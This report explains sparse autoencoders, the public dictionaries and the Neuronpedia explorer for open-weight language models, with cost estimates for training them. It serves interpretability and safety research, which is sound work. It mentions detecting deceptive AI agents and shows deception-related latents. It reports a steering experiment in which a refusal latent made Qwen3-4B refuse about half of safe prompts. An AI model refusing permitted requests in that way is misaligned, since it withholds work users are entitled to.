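# The research value of open sparse autoencoders and feature explorers for AI safety

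## What are sparse autoencoders, and which ones are public?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can recognise. One part might respond to French text, another to dates. Training produces a long list of these parts, called a dictionary. Since 2024, companies, university groups and individuals have published dictionaries for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The most extensive sets come from Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published dictionaries for some of the largest models. Websites such as Neuronpedia let anyone browse the entries.

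Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal computation to work out how it arrives at its outputs. They interest AI safety researchers because a model's internals might reveal something its answers conceal. In *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind DeepMind's first large SAE release, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) listed hoped-for uses that included preventing deception by autonomous AI agents, fixing hallucinations and debugging unexpected behaviour. They also called SAEs an immature technique, and later work has raised doubts about how much SAEs find that simpler methods miss. Training a good set is expensive, so many researchers outside the large companies rely on SAEs that somebody else trained. What they can study then depends on which models have SAEs available and on what an SAE feature is.

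### Activations and mixed neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. Researchers can record activations in the residual stream or at the output of either block.

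Loosely speaking, each position in an activation is a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so checking which texts make each neuron respond doesn't reliably show which concepts a model represents. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model often needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by representing each concept as a direction, a fixed set of proportions across many neurons. These directions overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

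The evidence for this picture is suggestive but not conclusive. Lieberum and colleagues point to several lines of work in which a good share of a model's activity looks like a sum of a few meaningful directions. But Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the same year, describes the idea as largely an intuition with little direct evidence outside toy models, though it counts the success of SAEs as some support.

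### How an SAE works

Let x be an activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer list f of M numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of weights, b a list of offsets, and σ a rule that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry is a latent, and a latent is active on a token when its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

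x̂ = Df + c

Each latent has its own column of D, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then sums the results and adds a constant c. M is much larger than n so that concepts that share neurons can have separate latents. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is typical. Most of its SAEs have sixteen times as many latents as the activation has numbers, so the 4,096 numbers in a Qwen3-8B activation become about 65,000 latents.

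Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the original activation and the corresponding number in the reconstruction. S(f) is a sparsity penalty that grows as latents become more active, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a network with more latents than inputs could reproduce the activation in infinitely many ways, and its latents would not have to mean anything. The penalty makes the SAE describe each activation with few active latents, and researchers hope that the shortest good description uses the same concepts as the model.

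*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, observes that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which doesn't guarantee that the SAE recovers the structure a researcher was looking for. Features therefore need to be distinguished from latents, though many papers blur the two. A feature is a concept that the model is supposed to represent, while a latent is an entry that an SAE has learned, which may or may not capture a feature.

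SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones for language models used the ReLU rule, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalised the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty). That penalty also shrinks the values of the latents that ought to be active. Two newer designs, which account for most of the large public releases, separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their size:

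- TopK keeps the K largest entries on every token and sets all others to zero. The number of active latents is fixed in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. A variant, BatchTopK, shares one budget across a batch of tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which training adjusts. An entry above its threshold passes through unchanged; anything below becomes zero. The penalty is a plain count of active latents, and that count can vary from token to token.

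JumpReLU's thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change to one usually leaves the number of active features unchanged. Ordinary training therefore provides no signal about which way to move the threshold. DeepMind's researchers work around this with an approximate gradient, known as a straight-through estimator.

An SAE is trained without a predefined list of concepts, so its latents have no names. Researchers usually label them through automated explanation, in which another language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short label for it.

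### A worked example

Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers, and an SAE has learned four latents. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every latent has an offset of −0.2 and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, and there is no constant c. The model's activation is (3.0, 1.8) on the token "juillet" in a French date and (−2.4, −1.8) on "return" in a computer program.

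| Latent | Direction | Encoder score, "juillet" | After threshold | Encoder score, "return" | After threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | (1, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 | −2.6 | 0 |
| French | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.8, −0.6) | −3.68 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Legal wording | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.16 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The score of the French latent on "juillet", for instance, is 0 × 3.0 + 1 × 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The dates and French latents are both active on that token, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as 2.8 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 1.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. On "return" only the code latent is active, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as 2.8 × (−0.8, −0.6) = (−2.24, −1.68), with a squared error of 0.04.

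The raw neurons would have been harder to read. A value of 3.0 in the first neuron could come from a date at strength 3 or legal wording at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 is also 3.0. A reader would need both neurons' values to tell these cases apart.

The example also shows how the loss balances squared error against the sparsity penalty. If the penalty is 0.05 for each active latent, the loss on "juillet" is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. Dropping the French latent would lower the penalty by 0.05 but raise the squared error from 0.08 to 3.28, so training keeps it. A TopK SAE with K set to 1 could keep only one latent per input. It would treat "return" as before, but on "juillet" it would keep only the dates latent and lose the information that the text is French.

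### How researchers measure and use dictionaries

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the example it is 1.5, because "juillet" activates two latents and "return" activates one. Real dictionaries commonly have an L0 between 10 and 150, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of latents.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the variance in the activations the SAE fails to rebuild. It divides the SAE's total squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation. The average of the two activations above is (0.3, 0), and guessing it both times gives a total squared error of 21.06. The SAE's total is 0.12, so its FVU is about 0.006, far lower than for real SAEs. Some papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU.

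L0 and FVU trade off, because more active latents give a closer reconstruction. FVU also treats all errors alike, whether or not the model depends on the lost information. Lieberum and colleagues therefore prefer delta loss, which measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstructed activation replaces the original. They add that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

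Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or suppressing a direction in its activations while it runs. Adding a latent's direction d with a chosen strength α changes the activation x to x + αd. Goodfire's 2024 version changes a latent's value, decodes the result, and then adds back the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, so that the edit changes nothing else. Setting the French latent to zero on "juillet" with this method turns (3.0, 1.8) into (3.0, 0.2).

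Steering can have side effects. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, along the direction of a latent linked to refusal. Refusals rose from 68.5% to 95% on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a set of questions for testing over-cautious models, but they also rose from about 3% to 52% on the safe prompts. When the steering exceeded a certain strength, refusals of unsafe requests fell towards zero.

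A linear probe is the main alternative to an SAE for detecting a known property. It is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so they have to decide beforehand what to look for. Training an SAE requires no labels, and researchers can search its dictionary for properties they had not thought of.

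A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it imitates a computation rather than describing a state. It learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, again using a few active latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that if a researcher holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between latents in different transcoders become linear. This makes it much easier to trace a circuit, the chain of steps by which a model gets from prompt to answer.

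### The public releases

The first widely used public SAEs were for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, published a set as *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and OpenAI released wider ones for the same model that year. Gemma Scope, which came next, was much larger. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs (over 2,000 if versions that differ only in sparsity are counted separately) and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. A set like this, which covers many layers, widths and sites of one model family, is called a suite. Later suites include Fudan's Llama Scope, DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope.

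Other releases cover only one or a few layers, often of larger or newer models. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is a single dictionary for layer 50 of a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* contains two dictionaries for one layer of R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers. Individuals released many of the others. Andy Arditi trained dictionaries for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b (dated September 2025 on Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page). David Chanin trained dictionaries for a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Chanin, in *Olmo 3 7B SAE*) and for Google's newest open family (Chanin, in *Gemma 4 SAEs*). A Hugging Face user trained another set on a reasoning version of the Allen Institute's model (dams2005, in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*).

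In the table, R stands for the residual stream, A for attention output, M for MLP output and T for transcoders. Width is the number of latents, and k means thousands. Base models are trained only to continue text, while chat models are trained further to follow instructions.

| Date | Release and body | Models | Layers and sites | Widths | Base or chat | Training data public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
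| 2024 | GPT-2 small dictionaries, Joseph Bloom | GPT-2 small | All layers; R | 25k | Base | Yes (OpenWebText) | Neuronpedia |
| 2024 | GPT-2 small dictionaries, OpenAI | GPT-2 small | Several sites, including A | Up to 131k | Base | Yes (OpenWebText) | Neuronpedia |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | 2B and 9B: all layers; R, A, M (T for 2B). 27B: three layers | 16k to 1M | Base; 9B chat at three layers | No | Lieberum and colleagues |
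| 2024 | Llama Scope, OpenMOSS (Fudan) | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers; R, A, M, T | 32k, 128k | Base | Yes (SlimPajama) | He and colleagues |
| Jan 2025 | Llama 3.3 SAE, Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50; R | 65k | Chat | Yes (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | Goodfire |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek R1 SAEs, Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Layer 37 | – | Reasoning | In part (OpenR1-Math) | Goodfire |
| Sept 2025 | gpt-oss SAEs, Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | Several layers, including 3, 11 and 23; R | 131k | Chat | Not specified | Neuronpedia |
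| 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All layers; R, A, M, T | 16k and 256k; up to 1M at four layers | Both | Base: no. Chat: prompts only | McDougall and colleagues |
| By Oct 2026 | Olmo 3 SAEs, David Chanin and others | Olmo 3 7B, 7B Think, 32B | 7B: layer 16; R | 7B: 65k | Base; 7B Think is a reasoning model | Yes for 7B Think (Dolma, Dolci) | Neuronpedia, dams2005 |
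| 2026 | Qwen-Scope, Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All layers; R | 32k to 128k | Base; Qwen3.5-27B chat | No | the Qwen Team |
| 2026 | Qwen3-Instruct SAE, Alibaba | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 1.7B and 4B: all layers; R, A, M. 8B: layers 0–8; R | 16k, 65k | Chat | Yes (FineWeb-Edu) | He and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Gemma 4 SAEs, David Chanin | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 31B | 31B: layer 30. E2B: layer 17; R | 65k, 131k | Base | E4B: yes (the Pile) | Neuronpedia |

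The Qwen3-Instruct SAE weights were not yet public when He and colleagues' paper appeared, but the paper said they would be published "in the coming months". For Gemma 4 31B, Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* offers a much fuller set than Chanin's single layer, with a 43,008-latent SAE for each of the model's 60 layers. Kruger's set is one developer's project and has labels for only 50 latents per layer. When Kruger tested those labels on fresh examples, 35.8% held up.

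Safety researchers mostly care about chat models, which are what people use, but most of the suites describe base models, and dictionaries trained on a base model can work badly on its chat version. According to the model card *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, the base-model dictionaries for Gemma 4 E4B explain about 90% of the variance, excluding outliers, on the kind of text they were trained on. On the chat version of the same model, variance explained was between −69 and −1,008, depending on the layer. Any value below zero is worse than guessing the average activation every time. Training on another 25 million tokens, a small amount, fixed this.

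That may be an extreme case. McDougall and colleagues also adapt base-model SAEs to chat models, and they cite earlier DeepMind results in which most latents transferred. Goodfire's experience with Llama 3 suggests why some adaptation is still worthwhile. Its researchers found that SAEs trained on ordinary web text transferred less well to chat, and they suspected that many of the latents that shape a chat model's behaviour activate on the special tokens that mark out a conversation, which web text does not contain.

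The releases also differ in whether their training data are public. The three largest suites, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, were trained wholly or mainly on text that their developers keep private, so outsiders can use these autoencoders but cannot reproduce them. Partly for this reason, He et al. chose FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The Olmo 3 models are the most open in this respect, because the Allen Institute has published the text it trained the models on, so a researcher can trace a latent back to passages the model learned from.

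The licences are mostly permissive. DeepMind publishes both of its suites under CC-BY-4.0, which allows any use with attribution, though the Gemma 2 models have a separate licence. Kruger's set is under Apache 2.0, which is similarly open. Qwen releases the Qwen-Scope weights under its own licence, and users of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 dictionary must accept Meta's community licence for the model.

Goodfire's Llama dictionaries are also incomplete, because before releasing them Goodfire removed latents it judged harmful, most of them related to graphic descriptions of crime. It removed about 30% of the latents for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, though both figures include dead latents, which never activate. The missing latents presumably include some that safety researchers would most want to examine. The same releases could also help people weaken a model's safeguards, and an assessment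 of research value does not measure that risk.

### How large are the models with dictionaries?

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the largest model for which a major developer has released a dictionary for every layer. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on any one token. Its dictionaries cover only the residual stream. Gemma 3 27B is the largest model with a suite that covers every layer and all three sites and includes transcoders.

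Single-layer dictionaries are available for much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents the SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which at 671 billion parameters is the largest model with any public dictionary. Few independent researchers can run a model of that size, so Goodfire also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each latent most strongly. Researchers without the hardware can read these to see what the latents respond to, but they cannot run experiments on the model.

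No open-weight model with a trillion parameters or more appears to have a public SAE. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training an SAE on three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and using it to steer the model's reasoning as it unfolded. The post does not announce a release of the SAE's weights, and neither Goodfire's Hugging Face page in September 2026 nor Neuronpedia's list of releases in October 2026 included an SAE for Kimi.

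Open-weight models have meanwhile kept growing. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Kimi K3 is 80 times the size of the largest Qwen-Scope model and about four times the size of R1. R1, the largest model with a public dictionary, is also nearly two years old, having come out in January 2025. Its age matters because size is only a rough guide to ability, and some small recent models outdo large older ones.

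## How much computing does a released dictionary save?

The saving depends mainly on whether a study needs one dictionary or a whole suite. At late-2026 prices, training a wide dictionary for one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model costs about $400 in rented computing. Repeating the whole Gemma Scope suite would cost about $130,000 and require a great deal of storage. Both figures are estimates from published training details, and real costs could be several times higher.

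### The cost of a suite

Among the large suites, Gemma Scope has the best-documented computing and storage use. Lieberum and colleagues report that creating it took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is roughly 1,100 terabytes).

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Researchers usually rent computing by the hour on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. A common choice is Nvidia's H100. Assume that it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. The suite would then take:

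6.3 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 44,000 GPU-hours

An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the computing would cost about $130,000. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, so a range of $120,000 to $155,000 is reasonable. These figures exclude salaries. They also assume a higher speed than an H100 would reach with the 32-bit numbers DeepMind used.

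### The cost of one dictionary

DeepMind's paper reports that an SAE with about 131,000 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI hardware. Most of the suite's SAEs of this width trained on 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches. At that speed, training one takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours.

To put a current price on this, it helps to count operations. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so the encoder and decoder together have 2 × 3,584 × 131,072 weights, or about 940 million. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token:

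6 × 940 million × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is 31 hours on one H100, or about $90. As a rough check, dividing the suite's total computing by its roughly 2,000 SAEs gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per SAE, which is in the same range.

Generating the activations used to train the SAE costs more than the training itself. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so putting 8 billion tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. That requires 100 H100-hours and costs about $300, which brings the total, including training, to just under $400. A researcher who needs activations only from a middle layer can stop the model halfway and save about $150.

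One pass through the model yields activations for every layer and site, so all the SAEs in a suite can share the cost of running it. The cost of a suite therefore comes mostly from training so many SAEs, some of them very wide. Gemma Scope's largest SAEs have a million latents and were trained on 16 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, each SAE of that size for Gemma 2 9B costs about $1,500 to train, excluding the cost of computing activations.

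All these estimates assume well-tuned code. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how long it takes to train small language models from scratch on typical academic hardware. Training with the best settings was on average 4.3 times as fast as with the defaults. SAEs are simpler networks, but a group training its first one could easily take several times as long as estimated.

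### Storing activations or regenerating them

DeepMind's storage figure also agrees with a direct calculation. Each activation from Gemma 2 9B contains 3,584 numbers, and each number takes four bytes at 32-bit precision, so 8 billion activations from one layer and site occupy about 115 terabytes, or just over 100 tebibytes, the unit the paper uses. Storing activations from every layer and site of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes.

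DeepMind stored the activations so that it could train many SAEs on the same data and retrain them whenever it wanted. It calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as generating them one more time.

For a group that rents its storage, keeping the activations can instead cost more than regenerating them. At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers have long charged for standard storage, keeping 115 terabytes would cost $2,300 a month, while regenerating the activations costs about $300. Gemma Scope's full 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month, more than three times the computing bill. Google presumably pays far less to run its own disks, and Lieberum and colleagues note that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure.

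An outside group can avoid most of this storage by training on activations as the model produces them and then discarding them. Lieberum and colleagues recommend this approach where disk space is limited or the training settings are known in advance. But the group must run the model again for each new training run, unless it trains several SAEs on the same stream of activations.

Storage also requires engineering work. Training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B at full speed means reading more than a gibibyte of data every second. DeepMind built a system of shared servers so that many training jobs could use the same reads. People who download the dictionaries also avoid this work, though the amount saved is hard to measure.

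### Why dictionaries that span layers cost more

A standard SAE describes one layer, but a concept may be spread across several, so Gemma Scope 2 includes two kinds of multi-layer dictionary. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of several layers together. A cross-layer transcoder approximates all of the model's MLP blocks. Each of its latents reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

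A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of decoder weights for every pair of layers it connects. In a 26-layer model such as Gemma 3 1B, that means 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 sets, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. The number of weights and operations in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the cost in three ways:

- Their code computes the decoder's output only for active latents. Since few latents are active on any token, the number of operations then grows roughly in line with the number of layers.
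- They split the decoder weights across many chips. This makes training possible but doesn't reduce the number of weights, so the method still needs a lot of hardware.
- They started from finished single-layer SAEs. Simply joining these together produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often have latents for the same concept. The researchers therefore went through the layers in order and, each time they selected a latent, ruled out the most similar ones in later layers.

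Even so, DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Its crosscoders cover four layers of each model. Cross-layer transcoders take more computing to train, but when McDougall and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 1B completed a test prompt, the cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the model's computation.

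### Cheaper ways to train

Gemma Scope is a high benchmark for cost, since later projects have spent much less. The simplest way to save is to train on less text. Alibaba Cloud announced that Qwen-Scope's SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, a sixteenth of what most of Gemma Scope's SAEs used. Training the $400 dictionary on that many tokens would cost about $25.

The release table in *Qwen-Scope* implies 544 dictionaries, one for each layer at each setting. If each was trained on 0.5 billion tokens, the suite took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, including those used to compute the activations. That is some 560 H100-hours, or $1,700. Gemma Scope took nearly 80 times as much computing. The real cost of Qwen-Scope was probably higher, since GPUs training narrow SAEs can spend more time waiting for data than computing. Qwen-Scope also covers only the residual stream, and shorter training may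 lower the quality of its dictionaries. Still, a university department could afford to train a similar suite.

To train Alibaba's other suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, He and colleagues used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs and 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. That is far less hardware than a large laboratory has, but they still describe the training as highly resource-intensive. For the largest of the three models, Qwen3-8B, they had finished only the first nine layers.

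Another approach is to train fewer SAEs. Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (*Group-SAE*, 2024) trained one SAE for each group of similar layers. They measured the angle between the activations of different layers on 10 million tokens, then merged the closest layers step by step. They chose the smallest number of groups that kept the layers within each group reasonably alike. If A is the computing needed to generate activations and T the computing needed to train one SAE, training an SAE for each of L layers takes A + LT, while training one for each of G groups takes A + GT.

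On Pythia-1B, a small open model, this reduced the total from 12.5 × 10¹⁸ to 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or from about $26 to $12 at H100 prices. The savings on two smaller models were 43% and 53%. However, the share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Shrinking every layer's SAE to reach the same number of operations gave worse reconstructions than this method. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, so the method may work less well on the models that safety researchers care about. Costs at this size are also so low that halving them matters little.

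The cheapest option is to adapt a released dictionary, so a release can save computing even for researchers who need a different one. DeepMind found that its chat-model SAEs for Gemma Scope 2 converged faster when it started training from the base-model SAEs. Training the Gemma 2 9B dictionary priced above on 25 million tokens, the amount that fixed the Gemma 4 E4B dictionaries, would take about 25 minutes on one H100 and cost little more than a dollar.

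### What academic groups can afford

The most direct evidence on academic computing is an April 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, which asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what they could use for a single project. They typically had four GPUs for a few days, and the common range was one to eight. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so even a $400 rental could be difficult for a group that can use its own machines for free. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, so it may not represent the field. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a November 2026 report, still relies on this survey.

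*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. Papers may understate the total. When the researchers compared 140 papers with what the authors told them, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than they had reported.

Academic hardware has improved, but large clusters remain uncommon. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. The median capacity was 1,248 trillion operations per second, almost exactly that of four A100s, the GPU generation before the H100. The sample includes industry papers, which tend to report more capacity, so the university median is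 probably lower.

Four A100s are therefore a fair approximation of the hardware in a reasonably equipped academic project. The table uses 40% efficiency for them, as it does for the H100, which gives a combined 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The first four rows are for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and include the computing needed for activations. None of the estimates includes storage or failed runs.

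| Task | Operations | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 131k dictionary (25 million tokens) | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 | $1 | 20 minutes |
| Train a 131k dictionary (0.5 billion tokens) | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | $25 | 7 hours |
| Train a 131k dictionary (8 billion tokens) | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 130 | $390 | 4 days |
| Train seven widths, 16k to 1M (4 to 16 billion tokens) | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 950 | $2,800 | 1 month |
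| Repeat Qwen-Scope | 8 × 10²⁰ | 560 | $1,700 | 19 days |
| Repeat Gemma Scope | 6.3 × 10²² | 44,000 | $130,000 | 4 years |

A typical group with efficient code could train one dictionary in a working week. The better-equipped respondents in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, who could use four GPUs for weeks, might be able to train something like Qwen-Scope, but no group with four A100s could repeat Gemma Scope.

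Access to computing varies widely around these averages, though. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, which are consumer GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Gemma 2 9B takes up about 18 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and training a 131k dictionary needs roughly another 15, so the work would have to be split across cards. With perfect splitting, the 8-billion-token run would take about 20 days. In the United States, shared national facilities may not make up for a lack of local computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* found that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category, used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023.

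Some evidence also suggests that computing is not the main obstacle. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found that respondents were more concerned about talent and data than about access to computing, with few differences between academia and industry. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in reported GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Neither result settles the question for SAEs. Researchers tend to choose projects that fit their equipment, so a study of published papers misses the projects that nobody started. But if skilled people are the scarcer resource, the engineering that a release saves may matter more than the GPU-hours.

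### When the saving decides whether a study happens

For a study of one known behaviour at one layer, a released dictionary is mostly a convenience. In their refusal experiment, for example, He and colleagues used a single latent and chose the layer with a method that needs no SAE. Training one dictionary for that layer of Qwen3-4B, on the 7 billion tokens they used, would cost about $120 by the same arithmetic. Kruger's set for Gemma 4 31B shows that individual developers can manage larger projects too.

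The saving is decisive for work that needs many dictionaries. Tracing a circuit requires a transcoder for every layer, and often SAEs for the attention blocks too. A researcher who doesn't know which layer a behaviour arises in needs dictionaries for several layers. Studies of SAEs themselves, such as how a broad latent splits into narrower ones as dictionaries grow, need SAEs of several widths trained on the same data. Training these would occupy four A100s for about a month, even at a single layer and sparsity level. Cross-layer transcoders are even harder to train because they need many chips at once.

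How much a released dictionary helps also depends on the size of the model. Running 8 billion tokens through the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 70B would take four A100s about 26 days, before any SAE training. Using Goodfire's dictionary for the same model requires only enough memory to run the model, about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form. The saving matters less for DeepSeek R1, because even at one byte per parameter the model needs more memory than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs have.

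Users of a released dictionary still have to run the model, though on far less text than training a dictionary requires. Searching 10 million tokens for examples that activate a latent in Gemma 2 9B takes one H100 about eight minutes. Memory can be a bigger problem. A 131k dictionary for that model takes up 3.8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so loading one for the residual stream at each of the 42 layers takes about 160 gigabytes, enough to fill two 80-gigabyte A100s before the model is loaded. Users may also need to label latents or adapt the dictionary to a chat model, and they have to check that it works on the kind of text they are studying.

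## What does a feature explorer add, and can its labels be trusted?

A feature explorer gives each latent a web page with example texts, a written label and tools for testing it. Someone who only downloads a dictionary has to run millions of tokens through the model to learn what the latents respond to. Neuronpedia, which hosts most of the dictionaries described so far, does this once for everybody. Its labels are good enough for finding latents worth a closer look, but not reliable enough to support a safety claim without further tests. Few of them have been through even the standard automated test.

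### One latent, from raw text to web page

A safety researcher might, for example, look up latent 12748 in one of DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. This SAE has 16,384 latents and covers the residual stream at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. According to the latent's page on Neuronpedia, the site ran 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public text collection, through the model and the SAE. The latent was active on 0.459% of these roughly 3.1 million tokens, or about 14,000. The site stores the strongest activations with the surrounding text.

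Three language models have labelled this latent from its strongest examples:

- GPT-4o-mini: "instances of deception and misinformation"
- Gemini 2.0 Flash: "Dishonesty, deception, or misrepresentation"
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: "lying, falsehoods, misrepresentation"

The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent opinions, because the models presumably saw much the same examples. Other latents are less clear. The three Neuronpedia labels for latent 2878 in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary are "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators".

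Each page also lists the next tokens that the latent makes more likely. To find them, the site multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For latent 12748, "lied" and "concealing" come fifth and sixth, behind odd fragments such as "AspNetCore", a web-programming term. For a latent from a newer Gemma 3 27B transcoder, labelled "deception, lying, dishonesty" on Neuronpedia, all ten top tokens are words for lying or deception, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Bengali. Its examples come from 238,145 chat prompts, about 40 times as much text as for the older latent. Some labelling methods also use these token lists. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method shows the labelling model the ten most promoted tokens along with 24 tokens of text around each peak.

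The finished page has a permanent address made up of the model, the dictionary and the latent's number, so a paper can cite an exact latent. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide, users can also vote on labels, write their own, leave comments and collect latents in shared lists.

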